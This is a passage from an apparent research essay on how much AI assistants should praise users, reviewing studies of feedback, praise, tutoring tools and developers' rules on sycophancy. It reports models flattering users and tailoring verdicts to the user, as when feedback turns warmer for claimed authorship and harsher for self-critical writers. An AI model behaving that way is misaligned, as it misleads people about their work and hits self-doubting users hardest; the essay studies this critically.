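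It is unknown how much affirming assistants change people's values. Peterson measured what models approve of, not what users come to believe. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that a reply can immediately change how people view their own conduct in one conflict. Only much longer studies could show whether people apply the lesson to the next conflict.

### What users gain

Many users value this support, and some told Caddy how much they love the constant praise. In the three-week study, users of the affirming assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than users of the neutral one did. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant, even though it retained nothing between conversations. However, their general emotional well-being was no better than that of the other groups, and they felt no better understood by the people around them.

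Comfort that lasts only an hour is still a benefit, especially to someone who is grieving at three in the morning and may have nobody else to talk to. A study that averages over thousands of everyday problems could easily underestimate that benefit. But comforting someone may not require approval. "I'm sorry, it sounds as if you miss her very much" acknowledges a feeling without judging anyone. The second pass that deleted validating language from Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant may also have deleted sentences like this, so the study can't show whether acknowledgement alone would have comforted people as well as affirmation did.

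Self-doubt is a different problem, because agreeing with a user can mean criticizing their work. If a writer says, "I think this is terrible," an assistant that agrees will call it terrible too. Naveed and Fain tested something similar by comparing feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a comment from the user, leaving out ties. When the user claimed to have written the work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in about 80% of comparisons, and when the user claimed to like it, in about 95%. When the user claimed to dislike it, the feedback became more positive in only 2% and more negative in nearly all comparisons.

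A sycophantic assistant may therefore give its warmest praise to confident writers and its harshest criticism to those who already doubt themselves. The users in this test were simulated, and none said both that they had written the story and that they disliked it, so a writer who criticizes their own story might get a kinder answer. Still, an assistant may not recognize when a user wants reassurance.

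All the participants in these experiments were adults, but 12% of American teenagers already turn to chatbots for personal support, according to a survey that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. The research on children shows the effects of a few sentences of praise from an adult, and the research on assistants those of a few weeks of affirmation. Neither shows how months of constant praise from an AI homework helper would affect a ten-year-old.

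## Withholding approval

The simplest policy is to prevent flattery by never praising users, and the research supports part of it. Compliments add little to what people learn from feedback, so users would probably lose nothing important if assistants stopped volunteering them. The case for refusing to tell a writer that a scene works when they want to know is much weaker.

### Three versions of the policy

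In the mildest version, the assistant gives no unprompted praise. It doesn't open with "Great question!" or admire the user's curiosity, but it says yes if the writer of the kettle story asks whether the quarrel works. A stricter version rules out praise even when the user asks for it, so the assistant answers "Is it any good?" with a description or a question. The strictest version rules out all evaluation, so the assistant can't call anything weak either.

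An assistant that reviews people's work can hardly follow the strictest version. "Try ending on the kettle" implies that the story would be better that way. Even "The last paragraph states its meaning outright" will sound like a complaint to most writers. With plainer descriptions, the assistant would still have to choose what to describe, and a writer who hears a lot about the ending and nothing about the dialogue will guess that the ending needs work.

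The instructions in one recent experiment illustrate the difficulty. Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, had seven language models assess lesson plans by trainee teachers. They told the models not to express "subjective judgements", but also asked for a total score, a mark on each of five criteria and suggestions for improvement. A marking scheme, which short stories don't usually come with, makes such judgements more consistent, but the model still has to decide whether a plan deserves the third level or the fourth.

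An assistant can follow the stricter version, but its feedback will be lopsided. It can say that the opening drags but not that the quarrel scene is good, so the writer can't tell whether it didn't mention the quarrel because the scene works or because other problems were worse.

An assistant that withholds approval would also have to hold out against users who keep asking for it. AFT's article for teachers advises them to show interest in the choices of a pupil who constantly wants praise, but to hold back explicit praise and not give in later, because the pupil would learn that asking again works. An assistant that declined to judge a story twice and called it wonderful the third time would teach its user the same lesson. Praise is evidently hard to withhold even on purpose, since the article's suggested reply to the pupil begins with a compliment, "You are working so well on your own".

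### Kohn's argument against "Good job!"

The best-known case for giving up praise is about children. Kohn (2001), in *Five Reasons to Stop Saying “Good Job!”*, argues that adults use praise to manipulate children into doing what is convenient for adults, such as eating without spilling. Kohn also thinks praise makes children depend on adults' verdicts and takes away the pleasure of deciding for themselves when to be proud. Kohn's other two reasons are that praised children lose interest in the activity and then do it less well.

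Kohn objects to the judging itself, and to approval that depends on pleasing someone. His objection differs from the common complaint that children get too much praise for too little, so a company would not answer it by training its assistant to praise only excellent stories.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the article suggests. Kohn cites Mary Budd Rowe's finding that students whose teachers praised them lavishly gave more tentative answers and dropped their ideas as soon as an adult disagreed. But *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) notes that teachers tend to give weaker students more praise, so the hesitancy may have come before the praise. The claim that praise makes students lose interest relies on research about rewards in general. In experiments on praise alone, interest rose on average among college students and showed no reliable change among children.

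The worry about dependence is more relevant to assistants. Kohn wants a child to announce "I did it!" rather than ask "Was that good?" An adult who pastes in a story and types "What do you think?" has asked for a verdict, and it would be odd to protect them from it. However, a writer needs to be able to judge a draft alone, and someone who can get a verdict after every paragraph may practise this less. A writer could also come to depend on an assistant's criticism in the same way as its praise.

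Instead of praising a child, Kohn suggests saying nothing, describing what the child did ("You put your shoes on by yourself") or asking a question ("What was the hardest part to draw?"). An assistant could easily do the same for a writer: "Neither brother mentions their mother. Did you plan that from the start?" Answering might teach the writer something. But some of Kohn's descriptions are hardly neutral. A child who hears "This mountain is huge!" in a delighted voice will probably take it as approval, even though the words contain no evaluation.

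Kohn also says that whatever replaces praise has to come with real affection for the child. A parent who stops saying "Good job!" still loves the child and can show it in other ways. An assistant has no such affection, so the argument doesn't fully apply to it. Kohn doesn't condemn every compliment, either. He accepts that genuine enthusiasm can be harmless and asks adults to watch how their words affect the child.

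### What praise adds to learning

A better argument for withholding praise is that praise doesn't teach people much. The most influential evidence comes from *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), which combined 607 effect sizes, based on 23,663 observations, from studies in which people were told how they had done. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

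Kluger and DeNisi attribute this to where feedback directs people's attention. Feedback helps when it makes people think about the task and how to do it, but it can do harm when it makes them think about themselves, because that leaves less attention for the task. A writer who reads "The last paragraph repeats what the kettle has already told us" thinks about the paragraph, while one who reads "You have a rare gift" may start wondering how gifted they are.

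By this reasoning, harsh criticism is as risky as praise, since "This is amateurish" also makes the writer think about themselves. In a later summary of their work, Kluger and DeNisi also report no average difference between the effects of information about success and information about failure. An assistant would therefore gain nothing by replacing compliments with sweeping complaints.

Hattie and Timperley's review draws on Kluger and DeNisi's results and many other meta-analyses. It estimates the average effect of praise on achievement at 0.14, far below that of most kinds of feedback. Useful feedback answers at least one of three questions: what the learner is aiming for, how they are getting on, and what they should do next. Praise such as "Good girl" has less effect because it answers none of them.

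Among the figures the review takes from Kluger and DeNisi are these:

| Feedback | Average effect on performance |
|---|---|
| With praise for the task | 0.09 |
| Without praise | 0.34 |
| Very threatening to self-esteem | 0.08 |
| Not very threatening to self-esteem | 0.47 |
| Designed to discourage | −0.14 |
| Not designed to discourage | 0.33 |

Hattie and Timperley sum up the first two rows by writing that "no praise" has a greater impact on achievement than praise. But the two figures come from different sets of experiments, so they don't show that removing a compliment from a reply would raise its effect from 0.09 to 0.34. The feedback with praise may have contained less advice or concerned harder tasks. The other rows have the same weakness. Still, the table is as much evidence against blunt assistants as against gushing ones.

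*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) has since revised some of these numbers by reanalyzing 435 individual studies, partly because the earlier method had counted some of them more than once. The average effect of feedback on learning fell from 0.79 to 0.48, but the differences between kinds of feedback remained large. Feedback on what was wrong, how to do better and how to monitor one's own work had an effect of 0.99, compared with 0.46 for simple correction and 0.24 for reinforcement or punishment. The last category mixes praise with its opposite, so it isn't an estimate for praise, but it fits the general finding that people learn more from feedback that contains more information. Half of the effects come from studies published in 1985 or earlier, long before today's AI assistants.

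An effect of 0.14 is small, but it isn't harmful. It is a good reason not to rely on compliments to improve anyone's writing, but it justifies removing them only if they displace something better or mislead people about how they are doing. One experiment suggests that compliments can mislead. According to Lipnevich and Smith, a 1987 study by Butler found that praised students thought they had been the most successful, although they had done significantly worse than students who received comments.

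### The same comments with and without praise

Lipnevich and Smith's own experiment is a better test than these averages because students got equivalent comments on their essays with or without a sentence of praise. The researchers also showed half of the students the grade for their first draft. The average marks for the revised essays, out of 100 and adjusted for the first draft, were:

| | No praise | Praise |
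|---|---|---|
| No grade shown | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Grade shown | 77.7 | 79.3 |

Lipnevich and Smith conclude that detailed comments work best without grades or praise, and the group with the highest marks did receive only the instructor's comments. But the first row is weak evidence for leaving out praise. The difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with fewer than 120 students in each group. The second row is stronger evidence, and it favors praise. Among students who saw their grade, those who also read a compliment scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, perhaps because the compliment made the grade less discouraging.

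The lesson about grades is clearer. In a 1988 experiment by Butler that Lipnevich and Smith describe, students who received only comments raised their scores by almost 30%, while those who received comments and a grade did worse than before. *Should You Show the Grade* (2026), from the National Council on Measurement in Education, an American association of testing specialists, calls the evidence against grading drafts fairly clear. An assistant that gives the kettle story "7/10" is grading a draft. If a company wants to remove one kind of evaluation from its assistant's feedback, it may do better to remove unrequested scores than compliments.

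The slight drop in motivation among the praised students is more worrying, since it was still there up to two hours later. Lipnevich and Smith knew of no earlier study with the same result. The wording of the praise may explain the drop in two ways. Even students whose drafts had earned a D or an F read "You made a good start with this essay", and some may not have believed it. Every compliment also came with an instruction to take some time and improve the essay.

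That instruction resembles praise that has made participants in other experiments less interested in their task. AFT's article describes a 1988 study by Audrey Kast and Kathleen Connor, in which children in third, fifth and eighth grade received written feedback on word puzzles. Some read only that they had done well. Others also read "I would like you to do even better on the next game", and found the puzzles less interesting than children who had read plain praise or nothing. The students with the essays may have reacted to the instruction rather than the compliment.

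The praise also had no reliable effect on students' positive mood just after they read it. Yet in follow-up focus groups described by Lipnevich and Smith (2009), students said that praise made them feel better but didn't directly help them learn, and they seem to have been right about the learning.

### The appeal of a simple rule

The strongest case for withholding praise is that praise adds little and assistants are bad at giving it. This case holds even if praise is harmless. Assistants' compliments vary only slightly with the quality of the work, and they praise people who have earned almost none. An assistant can leave out "What a moving piece of writing" without judging the story or having any idea of what to expect from its writer, but it needs to do both to praise the story in the right proportion.

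A company can also check a simple rule against compliments by counting them in ten thousand replies and seeing whether the number has fallen. Checking whether each compliment was deserved is much harder, because people barely agree on whether a story is good enough to praise. And a company that has given up compliments can't be tempted to adjust them to make users come back more often. These are serious advantages for a policy that reaches hundreds of millions of people.

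Withholding praise helps most when the praise has nothing to do with the request. Someone who asks when the last train leaves doesn't need to hear that it was an excellent question, and learns nothing from the compliment if the assistant gives it every time. But a rule against all praise also removes useful feedback. A writer who is about to revise a story needs to know which parts to keep, and "Keep the kettle scene as it is" is advice as well as praise. A ban that a company can enforce by counting positive words would probably remove both the empty compliment and the useful advice.

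### What people may lose

Positive feedback may help more with some tasks than with others. Hattie and Timperley cite experiments by Van-Dijk and Kluger in which positive feedback, compared with negative feedback, raised motivation for tasks people wanted to do and lowered it for tasks they had to do. Praise might therefore motivate someone who has chosen to write a story about their late mother, while the same person might get through a tax form faster if an assistant only pointed out the mistakes. If these results apply to assistants, a uniform ban would remove praise from the hobbies and private projects where it helps most. However, the experiments compared praise with criticism, not with saying nothing.

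People may also misread a lack of praise. Users who are used to compliments will take their absence as bad news, unless they know the assistant never praises anyone. Their reading may also depend on how well they think they have done. According to Hattie and Timperley, older students can take a neutral response to a success as a sign that the teacher thinks they are able, and a neutral response to a failure as a sign that the teacher thinks they are not. So the same neutral reply might encourage a writer who knows the story is good and discourage one who suspects it isn't.

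A neutral tone can also mislead users into thinking an assistant approves, even when it has chosen not to express an opinion. Cheng and colleagues found that people took neutral replies about their conflicts as approval.

Withholding approval would probably do the most harm to people who already doubt themselves. According to Hattie and Timperley, people with little confidence in their ability tend to feel worse after negative feedback, blame a lack of ability and try less hard at the next task. The stricter version of the policy would give them a list of faults and no sign that anything was worth keeping, and some of them might stop writing.

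That doesn't mean unsure learners need generous praise. The same review warns that undeserved success can lead people to handicap themselves, for instance by not preparing, so that they have an excuse if they fail. These people have received plenty of rewards but don't know what for. Some unsure learners also avoid another attempt after a success in case it spoils the result. In the experiments that included a group with no praise, people who saw only their scores mostly coped with failure about as well as those whose methods were praised. A neutral reply therefore seems fairly safe, as long as it doesn't only list problems. But those experiments lasted about an hour, so they don't show how people would respond to a year of writing with an assistant that never praised their work.

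### The complaints about GPT-5

People generally want praise. In a 1985 survey that Hattie and Timperley cite, 26% of adolescents wanted teachers to praise their schoolwork loudly and publicly, 64% preferred quiet, private praise, and 10% wanted the teacher to say nothing.

Some adults feel strongly about an assistant's manner, as OpenAI discovered in August 2025. Months after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o for flattering people too much, it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less effusive. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some asked for the old one back. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. On 15 August it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said these were not flattery and that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

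The episode is good evidence of demand for a warm assistant. It is weaker evidence of demand for praise, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and people who had talked to one model every day for a year may have missed its familiar style more than its compliments. The complaints also don't show how many users were happy with a plainer assistant, since those users had little reason to write to OpenAI.

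It isn't evidence that warmth or praise helped these users. Hattie and Timperley warn against confusing whether people want feedback with whether it helps them, and the same distinction applies to compliments. Still, a company can't ignore what people want. If an assistant is so dry that writers stop showing it their drafts, they won't benefit from its advice, however good it is.

OpenAI's remedy is also a poor example of useful praise. "Good question" could precede the answer to almost any question, so it gives the user no information about theirs. If people missed warmth, the assistant could have thanked them or taken an interest in what they were trying to do.

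### What developers require

Developers' published rules mostly forbid flattery but leave room for praise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has revised several times, publicly sets out how its models should behave. The early-2025 version was meant to make feedback more honest, and it contained the line about a firm sounding board quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*. It also described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. An assistant could meet both requirements by praising the kettle scene and criticising the last paragraph in a friendly tone, but it could also meet them without praising anything.

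In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. This leaves more of the decision about praise to the model. The new version usually treats a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what they want, so someone who asks for no compliments should get none.

In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. The constitution doesn't forbid praise, and Anthropic's test for sycophancy is whether praise is in proportion to merit.

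Anthropic came closer to a ban in the standing instructions it published for Claude 4 in May 2025. It told Claude never to begin a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, great or fascinating. Three months later, OpenAI was presenting "Good question" as an improvement. Anthropic's instruction applied even when the question was good, so it restricted praise as well as flattery. But it covered only the start of a reply, and Claude could still say later in the reply that a scene worked. In practice, this is close to the mildest version of the policy, and it is easy to check.

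Companies can also leave the choice to users. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has offered a selection of personalities, which at first included a blunt "Robot" and a supportive "Listener". A writer who finds compliments distracting can turn most of them off. The setting is less useful to a writer who enjoys compliments and doesn't realise how little they reveal about the story's quality. Most people probably never change the setting, so the company still has to decide how much its assistant praises them by default.

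## Leaving approval to people

An assistant that doesn't praise its users could still help them get praise from other people. The simplest way is to suggest a reader. For example, it could suggest that the writer of the kettle story show it to their sister.

The assistant could also tell someone else about a user's achievement. Suppose a pupil who has struggled with fractions for weeks solves five problems in a row. With the pupil's permission, the assistant sends the teacher a note: "Amira solved five fraction problems today without a hint. Last week she got most of them wrong." The assistant reports the result without praising it, and the teacher decides whether to say anything.

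The assistant could instead draft feedback for someone else to send. For example, it might suggest a comment on the last paragraph of the kettle story, "What does this add to the kettle?" A writing teacher would then read the story, shorten the comment, add a sentence about the quarrel and sign it.

No trial appears to have compared any of these designs with an assistant that praises users itself. The closest evidence comes from schools and tutoring companies, and most of it is about learning, not praise.

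### Suggesting a reader

A suggestion helps only if the user acts on it, and experience with Khanmigo gives some reason to doubt that many would. Khanmigo, an AI tutor released in 2023 by the online-learning non-profit Khan Academy, offers hints and questions but refuses to give answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some of them, chosen at random, did their remedial mathematics on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. Of these pupils, 96% tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Their gains were about the same size as those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

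Khan Academy had noticed the same thing with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Only about 15% of students with access use it, according to *Learning in the Open*. Kristen DiCerbo, who is in charge of learning at Khan Academy, told Education Week (2025) that many students answered Khanmigo's questions with "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK". Sal Khan, the founder, called it "a non-event" for a lot of students in a 2026 Chalkbeat interview, which the Star-Telegram also ran as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Khan compared Khanmigo to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, and said that some will but most won't.

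If that is true of a person in the same room, it is probably true of a sister in another town. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because most of the Tennessee pupils hadn't chosen to do extra mathematics, while someone who has written a story and typed "What do you think?" already wants an opinion.

Some commentators took Khan's remarks to mean that Khan Academy had given up on Khanmigo. Khan denies this in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* and says that the organisation rebuilt Khanmigo. It used to sit in a separate tab and now appears alongside the practice problems. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that a student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and a pep talk, but that after a wrong answer Khanmigo opens by itself and offers to work through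 the problem. Khan Academy reports a six-percentage-point improvement from its latest round of product tests, from October 2025 to April 2026.

Khan now describes a division of labour in which Khanmigo comments on each step and the teacher has more time for "motivating a discouraged student". This is close to leaving approval to people, apart from the pep talk. But Khan Academy made these changes because students weren't using the tutor, and its statements contain no evidence about who should praise students.

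The redesign does suggest that an assistant might word its advice more specifically. "Ask your sister where she got bored" gives the user a person, a reason and a question, all of which the user would have to think of if told "You could show this to someone." The sister will also find that question easier to answer honestly than "Is it good?"

Repeating the advice is riskier. Barshay reports that students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it met requests for answers with more questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a similar problem in a British trial by Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi, in which human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted. The tutors' most common reason for changing a message (44% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that the conversation didn't exasperate the pupil. One tutor described the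 typical reaction to another probing question: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

These students were tired of questions, but repeated suggestions to see a friend would probably be similarly annoying. A writer who asks for an opinion and hears "What does your sister think?" for the fifth time could switch to an assistant that will call the story stunning. It would be safer to make the suggestion once for each piece of work, after answering the user's question, and to drop it if the user isn't interested.

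Some users have nobody to ask. For a writer whose mother used to read every draft, "Is there someone you could show this to?" is a painful question. An assistant can mention writing groups, but finding one and learning to trust its members takes time. Other users have people around them but would rather not show them their work. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worry less about being judged by an AI than by a person, so these users may bring an assistant the work they are too embarrassed to show anyone else. If the assistant refuses to say whether any of it is good, they may never find out.

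Friends and relatives aren't always good judges either. The sister may praise everything her brother writes, dislike the story because it is about her, or be busy. Her pleasure in the story still matters to the writer in a way that an accurate assessment doesn't, but an assistant shouldn't present a relative's approval as a substitute for an informed opinion of the draft.

### Passing on news of an achievement

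Kraft and Rogers (2014), in *The Underutilized Potential of Teacher-to-Parent Communication*, tested the effect of sending parents news of their children's progress in a summer programme for high-school students who had failed courses. The study included 435 students (Education Week, 2015). The researchers randomly assigned parents to receive either no messages or one sentence a week from the teacher. Half of the parents who got messages received positive ones, such as "Jamaal stayed focused in class all week – great improvement!", and the other half were told what the student needed to improve. Education Next's *Summer School is Coming, Get Parents Involved* reports that 15.8% of students failed to earn credit without messages and 9.3% with them, mostly because fewer students dropped out.

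The messages also changed what parents and children talked about, which is what this design needs. But the messages about what to improve had the largest effect, so an assistant that reported only successes would send the less effective kind, at least for students who are close to failing. A parent who hears that Jamaal concentrated all week can congratulate him, while one who hears that he missed two assignments can make sure he does them. The study measured course credit, so the results don't show which message students would rather their parents received, or which did more for their interest in the subject.

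Telling teachers about their own pupils has had much smaller effects. *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost student achievement* (Duckworth, Ko and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 kinds of weekly email on about 140,000 American teachers whose classes used an online mathematics programme. The most successful email asked teachers to log in for an updated report on their students. Those students completed 5.06% more lessons over four weeks, or 3.30% more after correcting for the luck that usually helps the top performer among 15 interventions. Emails with information about the teacher's own class did 2.26% better than emails without it. The study did not measure praise, so it is unclear whether teachers who saw good news passed it on.

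Other studies have measured praise itself, mostly behaviour-specific praise, which names what the child did, as in "You put the scissors back where everyone can reach them, well done." In *Increasing Teachers' Use of Behavior Specific Praise Via Apple Watch Prompting* (2021), three preschool teachers received training and then prompts from a watch. The researchers withdrew and later restored the prompts to check that any change followed them. All three teachers gave more specific praise while they were receiving prompts. They also gave more general praise, so a reminder to be specific may also increase comments like "Good job!" Emailed and texted feedback also increased specific praise in *A Conceptual Replication of Targeted Professional Development to Increase Teachers’ Behavior-Specific Praise*.

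Greek primary teachers gave more academic praise after brief feedback on their teaching, according to *Teachers and school administrators’ experiences with professional development feedback*. The average rose from 10.1 instances in the first observation to 15.5 in the third. That analysis had no comparison group, and the teachers may have praised more because they had become used to an observer counting. Together, these small studies make it likely that a prompt can get a teacher to praise more, but they are much weaker evidence that the pupils benefited or that the teachers would have kept it up after many prompts.

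Software can also change how people respond to learners in ways that have little to do with praise. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,030 volunteers tutored small groups for an American university entrance test. Some received automated feedback on recordings of their sessions, with examples of when they had asked for learners' ideas or built on them. These tutors did both more often, and their learners explained their reasoning more, with increases of 8 to 15%. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues) describes a similar trial with 224 teachers in Utah.

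These trials mainly measured questions, reasoning and how tutors used learners' ideas, not praise. They still matter here because a tutor who says "Let's use Amira's method on the next one" has shown that a person was listening, which may please Amira more than a compliment would. But the feedback did not reduce volunteers' share of the talking, which was 91.5% among those who didn't receive it.

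This design can turn into surveillance. Pupils expect their teacher to see their results in a mathematics programme that the teacher assigned. But someone who shows an assistant a rough draft of a report at work may be doing so precisely because their manager won't see it. If the assistant might pass on what it learns, even only the good parts, people will be more careful about what they show it. In the older experiments on motivation, people who knew in advance that someone would evaluate them also lost some interest in the task, even when the evaluation was favourable.

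Consent only partly solves the problem. An employee may not feel free to refuse a manager, and a ten-year-old may not understand what they are agreeing to. Reports of good news also lead managers to draw conclusions when they hear nothing. If nine people in a team let the assistant report their successes, the manager will wonder about the tenth, and if a week passes without a message about one of the nine, the manager may conclude that nothing went well for that person. The assistant could avoid the worst of this by writing the note and leaving the user to send it. The company would then have no channel to the manager, but many users won't bother to send the note, or will feel that they are boasting.

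### Drafting feedback for someone to sign

The third design has the best evidence, because researchers have run randomised trials of AI that helps people teach. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 tutors who taught mathematics by text chat to about 1,000 American schoolchildren. Half the tutors had a button that produced three suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. Their students passed the short end-of-lesson test 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other tutors' students. For the lowest-rated tutors, the gap was 9 percentage points.

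This is one of the few trials that measured something close to praise, and tutors gave less of it when they had the AI tool. The researchers classified more than 350,000 chat messages. Tutors without the tool were about 10% more likely to give generic encouragement ("That's a good try!"), while those with it were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking. When asked whether their tutor cared how well they did, students in the two groups gave almost identical answers, averaging about 4.3 out of 5. So slightly less generic praise from a human tutor did no visible harm to the relationship, but the drop was small and students changed tutors so often that they may not have noticed it.

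*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the example of the writing teacher. In an economics course with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants commented on essays either alone or with AI suggestions that they could accept, change or dismiss. Each student received one kind of feedback on the first assignment and the other kind on the second. Essays improved more after the AI-assisted comments (effect size 0.50), but students did no better on a later test of the same material. A language model marked the essays against the same list of requirements that the tool used for its suggestions, so some of the improvement may be specific to the points on that list.

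The researchers also counted praise. The teaching assistants praised something 0.36 times per essay when they worked alone and 0.39 times with the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Most essays probably received no praise at all, even though the teaching assistants made between 6 and 15 comments on a first draft. Several said they knew encouragement was useful but didn't have time to write it. If AI assistants leave approval to people, users may get very little of it.

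One teaching assistant liked being able to insert the AI's positive comments without spending more time, yet the amount of praise hardly rose. This may be partly due to how the researchers classified comments. Many of the AI's remarks acknowledged what a student had done before asking for more, as in "You've identified the role of substitutes, but…", and these may have counted as summaries, which rose from 0.15 to 0.85 per essay. Essays did slightly better when the teaching assistants adopted more of the AI's criticisms, but the number of positive comments they adopted made no detectable difference.

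Human readers also disagreed with one another. The teaching assistants had practised marking to a common standard, but their scores still varied a good deal, though less when they used the AI. A user who takes a draft to one person gets a judgment based on that person's standards, which may be unusually harsh or kind.

In the British trial, the tutors sent 74.4% of the AI's messages unchanged. About a fifth of their edits, affecting roughly one message in 20, adjusted the tone or personality of a message. One tutor knew a pupil from helping her before and wanted to greet her with "Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!" Another thought the AI's emojis looked "a bit fake" and that pupils could tell.

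A tutor who sends a message unchanged may still have read it. These tutors had agreed to approve only what they would be happy to send themselves, and they knew that researchers would look at the results. But 14 of the 17 said the tool's most useful feature was being able to support several students at once. A school that buys such a tool to save money will be tempted to give each tutor more students, until tutors approve messages without reading them.

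At that point the signature becomes deceptive. If a teacher signs "I loved the kettle scene" without having read the story, the writer falsely believes that the teacher read it and loved that scene. Most of a compliment's value depends on who gives it. A correction loses much less of its value, because "You have used 'its' and 'it's' the wrong way round" is equally useful whether or not the teacher read the story.

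The writer might also find out. *The Motivation Ceiling*, a blog post by caitlinmaking, one of the researchers behind the experiment on believed and disbelieved human feedback, suggests that people who see through a claim of human involvement feel something like betrayal and stop trying. That is a guess, but the objection holds without it, because the teacher has misled the writer even if the writer never suspects.

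A tool can make this kind of deception less likely. Lu and colleagues' system left the final comment boxes and scores empty, so students saw only what a teaching assistant had entered. Marking took as long with the AI as without it, which suggests that people were still reading the essays. A company could go further and have the tool draft only questions and corrections, leaving praise to the teacher. The tool might highlight the kettle scene with the question "Did this work for you?", and a teacher who thought it did could say so in their own words.

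## Giving praise in a different form

An assistant that praises users could do so less often, name what is good, and leave praise out when it finds nothing that deserves it. Research on children offers some help with the wording, though it is clearer about what kinds of praise to avoid than about how to praise well.

### Five conditions for helpful praise

Henderlong and Lepper proposed that praise strengthens children's interest if they think it is sincere and it meets four other conditions. It should credit success to causes the children can control, let them feel they are acting by choice, make them feel competent without comparing them much with others, and set standards they can reach. About two decades later, Henderlong Corpus and Good concluded that newer research still fitted these conditions, and they put more weight on praise being specific and accurate. Henderlong Corpus co-wrote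 both reviews, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

Each condition suggests a rule for an assistant, but some of the rules have much better evidence than others:

| Condition | Rule for an assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Give the same verdict whoever wrote the story | Little direct evidence, and people also enjoy praise they know is empty |
| Controllable causes | Praise a choice the writer made, not their talent | Fairly good on how children feel after failing, poor on how well they then perform |
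| Autonomy | Don't add "keep it up" or "you should write another" | A few small experiments, mostly in agreement |
| Competence without comparison | Compare the draft with the writer's last one, not with other people's | Two small experiments with mixed results |
| Attainable standards | Explain what works, without superlatives | One classroom experiment on specific praise and one museum experiment on inflated praise |

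It is hard to require sincerity of an AI assistant, since nobody knows whether one can mean a compliment. A company can at least check whether its assistant praises a story as much when the user says a stranger wrote it as when the user claims to have written it. The ordinary model that Naveed and Fain tested would fail this test, because it usually became more positive when users said the work was their own.

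Henderlong Corpus and Good cite a 2017 study in which children who thought their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance were more depressed and did worse at school. The inaccuracy may not have caused the harm, since a depressed child may also hear praise differently. Still, the result is a reason to worry about too little praise as well as too much, but the formula for warranted praise penalises only the excess.

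Ordinary classroom praise meets these conditions poorly. According to Henderlong and Lepper, the educational researcher Jere Brophy found that teachers' praise was often vague, unconvincing and unrelated to what pupils had done, and that teachers often gave it because pupils were fishing for it. Such praise did not correlate with achievement. Studies of expert tutors found that the least effective ones praised most effusively, though tutors whose pupils are struggling may feel a greater need to cheer them up.

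### Saying what was good

The main experiment on specific praise, by Chalk and Bizo (2004), compared it with general praise in mathematics lessons for British Year 4 pupils, who are eight or nine years old. Henderlong Corpus and Good report that specific praise led pupils to spend more time on task and think better of their own ability.

The pupils may have responded partly to the teacher's attention as well as the specific wording. A teacher can say "Well done" from across the room, but has to look at a pupil's work before saying "You lined up the columns this time." An assistant processes a user's whole story whether it writes "Lovely work" or "The kettle scene works," so being specific may add less to its praise than to a teacher's.

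The stronger argument for specific praise is that people can use it. In 2013 interviews that Henderlong Corpus and Good describe, primary-school pupils complained about feedback that told them exactly what to do, but wanted praise that pointed to strategies they could use again. If the writer of the kettle story is praised for leaving out the mother's name, they can do the same in another scene, but they wouldn't know what to repeat if they were told only "lovely work".

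### Improvement or comparison with others

An assistant might tell a writer, "This is better than most stories I see." *The Effects of Social-Comparison Versus Mastery Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger, 2006) tested this kind of praise on American fourth- and fifth-graders. After doing well on puzzles, some children heard comparisons with their peers, such as "Most kids don't do as well as that!" Others heard mastery praise, which is about learning or improving, such as "You've really learned how to solve these!" The rest heard only their scores.

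All the children then made drawings out of circles. In the first study, with 86 children, the experimenter made no comment on the drawings. In the second, with 78, she rated every child's drawings "Great". Finally, the children chose between a short and a long version of another drawing task. The researchers took choosing the long one as a sign of interest:

| Chose the longer task | Comparison praise | Mastery praise | Score only |
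|---|---|---|---|
| No comment on the drawings | 30% | 63% | 29% |
| Drawings rated "Great", boys | 71% | 57% | 50% |
| Drawings rated "Great", girls | 50% | 64% | 92% |

In the first study, mastery praise did best and comparison praise did no better than a score alone. The questionnaire results were less clear. Children who had heard mastery praise reported more interest than those who had heard comparison praise (3.86 versus 3.49 out of 5), but not reliably more than those who had heard only their scores (3.66).

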